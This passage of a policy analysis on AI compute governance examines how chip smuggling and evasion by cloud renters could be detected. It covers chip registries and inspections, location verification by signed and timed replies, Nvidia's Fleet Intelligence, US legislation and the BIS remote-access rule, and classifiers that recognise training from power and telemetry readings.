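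In these cases the evidence came from people, payments and paperwork, not from the chips. It was good enough for prosecution but usually came too late to keep the hardware out of China. It can still help prevent later shipments from being diverted, because a seller who learns that a buyer is a front will stop supplying it.

### Registries and inspections

A chip registry is a central record of each chip's serial number, buyer and location. A defender could use it to look up where each chip should be, but it would be only as reliable as buyers' reports. Sellers in the cases above already had customer records, which prosecutors say were false. Someone therefore has to check the registry against the chips that are actually in the building.

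An inspector doesn't have to see every chip. The inspector can pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a share m of the chips is missing, the chance that at least one of n picks is missing is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If Megaspeed really were missing 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, an inspector who checked ten at random would have a 99% chance of discovering that some were missing. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check 230 for a 90% chance.

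This arithmetic works only if the inspector can recognise a real chip. In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 servers at the suspect customer's warehouse, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas, and that the real servers had already gone to China. The smugglers allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

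Inspectors could also have asked where the customer would plug the servers in. Prosecutors say the customer produced false leases as evidence that it had enough datacentre space. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for H100s, they would draw about 112 megawatts. The actual draw would be higher because about half were newer chips that use more power. Satellite images can confirm whether a site of that size exists. The check is weaker for a customer who rents space in several buildings, but it costs little and doesn't depend on anything inside the warehouse.

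Staffing limits how many datacentres the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can visit. BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which Gerut reports would double its export-control workforce. Even then, it could visit only a small fraction of the world's datacentres each year.

### Timing a chip's reply

A replica can't answer a question that only the real chip can answer, and this is the basis of location verification. The method needs landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. It works like a login with a hardware key, except that the landmark also times the reply:

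1. Before the sale, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip and records a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the registry.

The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance is at most

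v × t / 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 1,000 km each way. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A cautious verifier uses the larger limit, since radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. It doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. With replies to several landmarks, the verifier can narrow the chip's location to where all the circles overlap.

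An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the chip can seem farther from the landmark than it is, but never nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that slow replies would leave a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

Satellite positioning (GPS) would be far more precise than timing replies, but its signals often don't reach inside datacentres. They are also easy to fake, for as little as $200 according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Timing replies locates a chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 km. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not near a border. For a chip 150 km from the border, with a landmark right beside it, the whole exchange, including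 signing, would have to take less than one millisecond to show which side the chip is on.

Real networks are slower than light in fibre because data takes detours and waits in queues. A chip in the right place may therefore fail the check unless a landmark is nearby. IAPS also warns against calibrating the system on ordinary internet speeds, because a private fibre line can be faster and make a distant chip look close.

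IAPS estimates that a software-only system for detecting smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. The difference may be because landmarks around a few high-risk countries would cost less than a global network. Both sums are small compared with $2.5 billion of servers. A demonstration on H100s used servers anyone can rent from Google, so a verifier may not have to build its own.

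### Chips that don't answer

A chip that is switched off can't sign anything. Smuggled chips will mostly fail to respond to location checks, because their new owners have no reason to connect them to a landmark. But many chips with honest owners will also fail to respond, since they may be in storage, under repair or behind a broken network connection. If 2% of 100,000 registered chips failed to respond for such reasons on a given day, investigators would have 2,000 chips to ask about.

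The number of chips that go silent together helps a verifier distinguish theft from repairs, because repairs affect a few chips at a time, whereas a stolen shipment goes silent all at once. Theft is hardest to detect when a shipment has never been online, because new chips often wait months for a building or a power connection. If installation normally takes about three months, a verifier can't treat silence as suspicious much sooner than that, and by then smugglers could have moved the chips to China and started using them.

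Location verification therefore protects future shipments better than those already delivered. Suppose the suspect customer in the Super Micro case had bought its $2.5 billion worth of servers evenly over two years, or about $104 million a month. If the manufacturer had stopped selling after three months of silence and one month of enquiries, about $420 million worth would have gone missing, a sixth of the total. The defender could shorten the delay by requiring owners to connect stored chips briefly after delivery, or by having an inspector switch on a random sample.

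Another weakness is that someone could extract the secret key from a chip. A decoy in the permitted country could then use the key to answer every challenge while the real chip works elsewhere. James Petrie, a hardware-security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers, says that Nvidia's keys are inside the chip and very hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia didn't design this protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. Extraction takes specialised equipment, and each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That is probably too much trouble for a trader with a few hundred chips, but a state might find it worthwhile.

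Tee and Happel propose instead to identify each chip by the tiny manufacturing differences that make it unique. These differences affect the order in which the chip's parts finish when they compete to update a shared counter. The verifier runs this race on each new chip many times, with different starting numbers, and stores the results. Later it sends the chip one of those numbers and checks whether the result matches the stored one. A decoy would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer, and the extra delay would reveal the decoy.

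They tested the idea on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the patterns stay the same as chips age, move or heat up, or that an attacker couldn't imitate them. Accuracy could also fall with millions of chips to tell apart.

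Timing may be the bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, 290 times as long as the 10-millisecond round trip. An operator who made the calculation 1% faster than the verifier expects would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. So the fingerprint could already help confirm which chip is in a rack during an inspection, but it needs to be much faster, or very consistent in its timing, before it can confirm a location remotely.

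### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The company announced it in December 2025, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, as an optional tool for keeping datacentres running smoothly. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are cloud providers that specialise in computing with graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips, from all makers, in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

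The operator installs a small program on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program reads the chips' power draw, temperature, workload and errors, and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. The program can't change anything on the server. Once a day, or on request, it also collects an attestation from each chip, which is a signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it runs. Nvidia's service compares the statement with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

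Nvidia has published less about how it determines location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers can be used to estimate which country it is in. This sounds like the timing method described above, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said how it will check locations during government audits or when the requirement takes effect. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has announced no penalty for providers that refuse.

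Attestation works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor H100s and H200s, the chips in most of the prosecutions, but doesn't attest them. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than the chips, since the earlier demonstration of location verification relied on the H100's ability to prove its identity.

A government that relies on Fleet Intelligence has to trust both the operator and Nvidia. The operator decides which servers get the program, and the service can't detect a chip without it. Nvidia has published the program's code, so customers can see what data it sends, but an inspector can't tell from the code whether every server is running it. Nvidia could find the missing chips by comparing its sales records with the list of enrolled ones. But Nvidia also makes the keys, judges the results and earns money from every sale. This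 matters in the dispute over Megaspeed, where outsiders have no independent count to compare with Nvidia's. A government could depend less on Nvidia by running its own landmarks and keeping its own copy of the registry.

Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites in person. Requiring customers to install the program should work reasonably well for neoclouds that expect to buy from Nvidia again. A front company that plans to disappear after one large order could just not install it, so Nvidia would have to hold back later deliveries until it receives reports from the first chips.

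### The two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal duty. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

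Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Commerce Department's choice between them matters because location tracking with a signed and timed reply is hard to fake, whereas an inventory could amount to a count of servers like the one in August 2025. The rule would do little about chips already in China, whose owners wouldn't install an update that reports on them, or about chips that Huawei makes there.

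Supporters argue that BIS could use location data to decide where to send its few investigators. IAPS adds that the data could reduce the need for bans on whole countries, since honest buyers in high-risk countries could prove that their chips are still there. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped to get their orders approved, although he worried about another layer of compliance.

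In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that tracking isn't feasible at scale, would create new security weaknesses, and would burden law-abiding firms more than smugglers. Industry groups made a similar case in July 2025, when they asked Congress for a full feasibility review before acting. The feasibility objection is weaker now that Nvidia plans to require such a system. Hoefer also says that operators can route location signals through other computers. Rerouting would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but if the check uses timed and signed replies, rerouting only makes the chip look farther away. The burden on honest firms is a better objection, because they are the ones who will have to explain every chip that doesn't reply.

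Transformer reports concerns that foreign buyers will distrust American chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. Nvidia has tried to reassure buyers that its chips contain no hardware tracking or kill switch. Timing a reply requires neither and reveals nothing about the customer's data, but buyers may not see the difference. The 180-day deadline is also disputed. Changing a chip's design takes two to three years, but the keys are already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS thinks a software update could take as little as six months.

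The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on informants instead. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would pay them 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, protect them from retaliation by their employers, and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Its sponsors argue that BIS needs people with inside knowledge to come forward, and the prosecutions support this argument, since large schemes involve sales staff, brokers, shippers and warehouse workers. In February 2026, BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million for illegal shipments to China, and an informant's share of a fine that size would be $25–76 million. But the rewards come from fines the government has collected, so an informant who reported a front company abroad with no assets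 would get nothing.

Hoefer's remaining objection applies to every method of checking location. A chip in a lawful datacentre in Singapore will pass each check even if the customer using it over the internet is a company that could never have bought the chip.

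## Knowing who is using rented chips

The cloud provider that rents out the chips is best placed to notice such a customer, because it signs the contract, takes the money and runs the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use providers as intermediaries, as they already use airlines and banks. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks must verify customers' identities and keep records that help stop illicit payments.

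### What a provider already sees

A provider can learn a lot about a job without reading the customer's data. The table follows the lists in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), which builds on work by Heim and colleagues.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, login times, device and language | Yes | Who the customer claims to be |
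| Number and type of chips, and for how long | Yes, to reserve the hardware | The most computing the job could have done |
| Traffic between servers, traffic in and out, energy use | Yes, to look after the equipment | Whether the chips work as one cluster, and whether they serve outside users |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers | What kind of job it is |
| Code, training data and settings | No, to protect customers' privacy | What the model is for |

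Providers can use a customer's bill to work out the most computation the customer could have done. They charge by the chip-hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that they can convert chip-hours into total operations. Suppose a customer pays for a million H100-hours. At 10^15 FLOP a second per chip, the chips could have done at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The customer may have done much less, but the bill alone is enough to rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

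Network records help show what type of job a customer is running. Chips training a large model exchange huge amounts of data with one another and normally send almost nothing outside the datacentre, whereas a service that answers users' questions has to communicate with those users. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to recognise large training runs from such records. They think a provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

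These records can also give an early warning. In the earlier example, 32,000 H100s take 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A provider that set a warning at 1% of that total would receive it before the end of the first day. Even if the government then took ten days to respond, it would stop the run before most of the work was done. No method of watching a datacentre from outside is nearly as fast. However, the records allow this only if the whole job runs at one provider, under one name, and the provider chooses to report it.

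### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to a person or company. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and compare what customers say about their computing jobs with the records. As enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers who break the rules. Providers already do some of this, and they routinely close accounts.

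The roles are harder to fill when the provider and the AI developer are the same company, or close partners. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's use of its own chips, so that no company could avoid them because it isn't technically a customer. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and a government would need some other way to check the report.

### Jobs split across accounts and providers

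A customer who wanted to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP could rent 8,000 H100s from each of four providers. Each provider would see only a job of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large payment into parts too small for a bank to report.

Seferis and Fist consider customers who split a training run into parts and run them one after another, customers who run the parts at the same time, and customers who disguise a training run as something else. In the first stage of their proposed method, the provider compares each job's total operations, speed and traffic between servers with set limits. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over one or two counts as possible training. If the law's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24 FLOP at this stage,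 so that the provider can also detect the parts of a split run.

The provider then adds up the computation in each customer's flagged jobs over every time window. It combines jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange enough data to be parts of the same run. Somebody inspects the customer if the total passes the legal threshold or the combined speed exceeds a limit. Seferis and Fist would set that limit low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three years. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit would be roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed.

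They argue that this catches a large job split into parts and run in sequence, because the parts add up to the same total. They also argue that disguising a training run doesn't help, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that the training needs.

Jobs that run side by side are harder to detect. Their parts have to exchange updates to the model, which are one terabyte each for a full update to a model with a trillion weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a site training the trillion-weight model would still send about 3.5 gigabits a second on average, or 3.4 petabytes in 90 days. A provider could notice that much traffic, but the same paper says detection is likely to be difficult unless providers share information, and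 that customers could probably mask the pattern. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts can train with almost no exchange between them.

### What the method takes for granted

Seferis and Fist don't test their method on real customers' records. Their conclusion, that detection is probably feasible, follows from five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can train leading models.
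- Providers can record the measurements the method needs.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Nobody will wait longer than about 18 months for a new leading model.

The number of providers looks too low. Owners outside the top five had about 5.8 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. That is enough for about 180 clusters of 32,000, though much of it is in smaller clusters or belongs to companies that don't rent it out. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't important, which is fair if a central body receives all the reports.

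No such body exists, and the reporting assumption is the weakest of the five. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes a different objection. If customers can disguise training as other work, a provider can't tell what its own chips are doing, and the defence against split jobs fails. Seferis and Fist would reply, correctly, that a disguised job is still a large job, but a provider that can judge only by size has to inspect every large customer. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, calculated as if the chips ran at full speed, would flag anyone who rents 130 H100s for 90 days, which costs about $740,000. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to pay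 for leading models, but far more companies can pay $740,000.

The most serious gap is that the method adds up jobs separately for each customer. If one buyer appears as five unrelated companies, each company's total may stay below the threshold. Detecting a split job therefore depends on know-your-customer checks, in which the provider establishes who the customer is and who owns it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these checks can also cover the customer's key staff and stated purpose.

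### Why a provider would look

RAND, a US research institute, used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, to study how cloud providers can detect misuse. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study recommends combining measurements of computing with know-your-customer checks. The checks help reveal a customer's identity and intent and don't depend on a size threshold.

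The simplest inspection game, which isn't RAND's own model, shows how much depends on the provider's incentives. Let k be what an inspection costs the provider, and let H be what the provider loses if it lets a forbidden job through. Assume that an inspection always exposes a forbidden job. Inspecting then pays only if the share of jobs that are forbidden is above

k / H

Customers are deterred only if the provider inspects more than a share G / L of jobs, where G is the customer's gain from cheating and L is the penalty, as in the earlier discussion of deterrence. But once the share of forbidden jobs falls below k / H, where k is the cost of an inspection and H is the provider's loss from a missed forbidden job, the provider saves money by inspecting less, and customers gain from cheating again. If an inspection costs $10,000 and a missed job costs the provider $1 million, the share of forbidden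 jobs settles at about 1%.

A heavier penalty for customers doesn't change that 1%, because the provider responds by inspecting less. Cheaper inspections or larger fines for providers that miss violations would lower it. A provider that loses nothing when a customer breaks the rules has no reason to inspect, and it earns money from every customer it keeps. A government could also require providers to inspect a fixed share of jobs, slightly above G / L, whether or not each inspection pays for itself. Real providers and customers won't calculate this precisely, but the result is a good reason to put legal duties on providers as well as their customers.

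### How renting became an export question

The 2023 US executive order required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* explains that providers would have had to set up identification programmes, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report on their progress. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

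Export controls had a related gap. In October 2023, BIS restricted the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule didn't specify whether this included renting the chips to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity wasn't covered by export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies could rent chips there that they couldn't buy.

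BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using datacentres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a datacentre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among 22 such countries.

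The rule applies to datacentres anywhere in the world and covers renting through an intermediary. It also covers using the chips to train models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a datacentre takes on a restricted customer after the chips have arrived, whoever holds the chips needs permission for the new use. Datacentres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

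### What 12 million units amounts to

A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

990 × 16 = 15,840

It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The scores of all the chips add up, so the threshold is

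12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

This agrees with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. It would take fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to reach the threshold, because each one is faster.

A customer with 758 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days. That is more than the limit at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take over ten years. The same chips could run about 47 copies of a model with a trillion weights, and would cost about $48,000 a day at Spheron's price. Under the rule, restricted companies can therefore rent enough computing at each site to run a useful service, but not enough at any one site for a leading training run.

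### A megawatt inside a large site

Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting a violation just above this threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts, or 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt datacentre. Epoch AI's estimates of how much power a site's computing hardware draws can easily be wrong by far more than that. Even if the chips were in their own building, a one-megawatt datacentre would be smaller than the sites that image classifiers reliably find.

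A better camera wouldn't reveal who is renting the chips. The chips draw the same power for a Chinese customer as for a Malaysian one, and a location check such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can only confirm that they are in the right place. The rule has to rely on what datacentres know about their customers and what they tell suppliers.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a foreign datacentre's customer checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the datacentre can't or won't answer, that is a warning sign. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Being aware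 that such use is highly probable also counts as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

In the inspection game, the rule raises H by giving suppliers and datacentres something to lose if they ignore an obvious problem. It is less effective against a convincing lie, because a front company could produce false ownership papers, just as the leases in the Super Micro case were allegedly false.

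The rule partly addresses jobs split across datacentres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that datacentres count as one if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a restricted company rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unrelated datacentres, it would have 14,000 H100s without any single site exceeding the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the sites would count as linked if the company then used all the chips for one job. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are added together as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

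No single datacentre's records would show the total of 14,000, so someone would have to combine records from several datacentres. Host governments may be able to help. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said datacentres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures wouldn't identify the customers, but they would help investigators check a datacentre's account of how many chips it has and how busy they are.

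### Cost, privacy and front companies

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the agency's powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to object.

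According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people who would rather leave cloud access open argue that renting lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps customers for American firms, and preserves leverage for later. The argument has some merit, because a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip sold to China can't be taken back. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, similarly argue that controls on renting can be more flexible and precise than controls on shipping chips, and can target just the heaviest users. But CNAS finds that the government can't see what happens on commercial clouds. Renting gives the government that view only if providers keep good records and share them, which is what the customer checks are for.

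The checks take up honest companies' time and money. Heim and colleagues expected the burden to be small because it would fall only on customers whose jobs cost at least tens of millions of dollars. The new US threshold of 758 H100s is lower, since renting that many for 90 days costs about $4.3 million. Many ordinary businesses spend that much on computing, and a datacentre has to establish who owns each business before it can rule it out.

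Privacy is a problem even if nobody reads a customer's data. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in a company's chip-hours could infer that it was training a new model. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report jobs under customer identifiers instead of legal names. That would hide the names from other providers, but whoever assigns the identifiers still has to know which companies have the same owner, or jobs split among them will go unnoticed.

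Customers can also move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues think their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, and warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. The US rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so it reaches further than a purely domestic rule, but it has much less power over datacentres that use Huawei chips.

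The hardest customers to catch are those that hide their identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes criminals who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate, and who hide behind several layers of resellers. Others buy stolen credentials. These methods suit small, short jobs, because a customer that uses hundreds of chips for months has to keep paying and logging in. Each payment and login gives the provider another chance to notice, for example, that a supposedly Malaysian company is funded and directed from another country.

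A state has the money and patience to set up a company with a real office, local directors and a plausible business, and to pay the company's bills on time for years. The ownership check may then find nothing wrong, and the provider can only look for signs of misuse in how the chips behave.

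## Telling what the chips are doing

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from measurements such as its power draw, temperature or memory use. Most research on it focuses on detecting whether a chip is training a model, because most proposed agreements would limit training. Large training runs also produce a regular pattern in the power draw that few other jobs share.

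### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip runs its share of the data through the model and works out how the weights should change. The chips then exchange results so that they all make the same changes, and no chip can start the next step until the slowest one finishes. Computing takes much more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with every step.

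Operators know this rhythm well because it strains the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) describes large power swings in jobs that use tens of thousands of chips. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and only 7 while exchanging results. The computing phase typically takes up 55–80% of each step, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

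A step often takes about a second, but this varies widely. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

The rhythm gets easier to see as the job grows. If 10,000 chips rise and fall together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, as chips answering different users' questions mostly do, the ups and downs largely cancel out. The total swing then grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 100 times that of one chip.

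Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the same difference to look for jobs that span several sites. Their method compares the power draw at several grid substations once a second and raises an alarm when the readings start to move together. It worked well on a simulated grid with three AI datacentres. A grid operator could perhaps use it to notice a job split among datacentres whose owners don't share records. But if the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, as in the INTELLECT-1 training run, their power draw wouldn't move together from one second to the next.

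### Where to measure

AI chips have built-in counters that report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. A verifier can read these counters, clamp a probe around a chip's power cable, or put a meter on the whole site's electricity supply.

| | Counters on the chip | Probe on the power cable | Meter for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per second in the studies below | 1 | 200,000 to 10 million | 2 or more |
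| What it measures | Nine quantities for each chip | Current to one chip | Total power of all the chips |
| Equipment | None for the readings, but trustworthy ones need new chip features | One probe per chip, and probably inspectors on site | One meter, or a few |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The operator, or the chipmaker's protections | Nobody, if the operator can't tamper with the probe | Nobody, if the operator can't tamper with the meter |
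| Evidence | Nine models of chip, up to eight chips at a time | One chip | Simulation |

Counters are the least disruptive option because reading them doesn't slow the job down, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects similar readings. But the readings pass through the operator's own computers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even an H100 has no sealed log of its use. To rely on the counters, a verifier would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them, as well as proof that the monitoring software is genuine.

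Monfared and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a chip is busy without trusting the counters. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is also doing other work. This could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is in use. But the puzzles themselves use power and produce heat, and a slow answer doesn't show what the other work is.

A probe on the power cable bypasses the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect that the verifier would need to monitor it on site continuously. The operator also has reason to worry about what the verifier could learn, because other researchers have recovered a model's design and weights from physical traces. A probe that takes fewer readings would probably reveal less.

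A cluster of 32,000 chips might need only one site meter, but it would need 32,000 probes unless one probe can cover several chips, which nobody has tested. The meter has to be fast enough to pick up a rhythm of one beat a second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips where the monitoring system is too slow for this, because it reads even critical equipment only every three seconds at best. The power readings from the power supplies in Meta's racks are also consistently too high. A verifier should therefore expect to install its own meter instead of asking for the operator's readings.

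### Classifiers taught to recognise training

Usually, a program learns from labelled examples which features of the readings distinguish training from other work. The verifier can then use the resulting classifier on other chips.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own counters to tell training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on runs not used to build it. It wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the work that wasn't training.

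The classifier was also right at least 99% of the time on a model of chip that the researchers had left out of its training examples, as long as nobody was disguising the jobs.

They then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier, retraining it after each round. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier, and the detection rate for one disguise fell to 6%. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier detected all of the jobs whose disguise it had seen and 43–87% of those whose disguise it had not. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and keep updating it.

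Jobs that used several chips were harder to disguise. Before retraining, some disguises cut detection of these jobs to about 71%. Once retrained, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them, even under disguises it hadn't seen. These jobs matter more than single-chip jobs because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. But the largest jobs in the study used eight chips, far fewer than 32,000.

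Rahman and Tajdari think energy may become the best clue in the long run. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, and an operator can't train the model without that extra computation. The clue is weaker in practice because the counters don't show how much text a chip has processed, and inference on three times as much text takes about as much computation as training.

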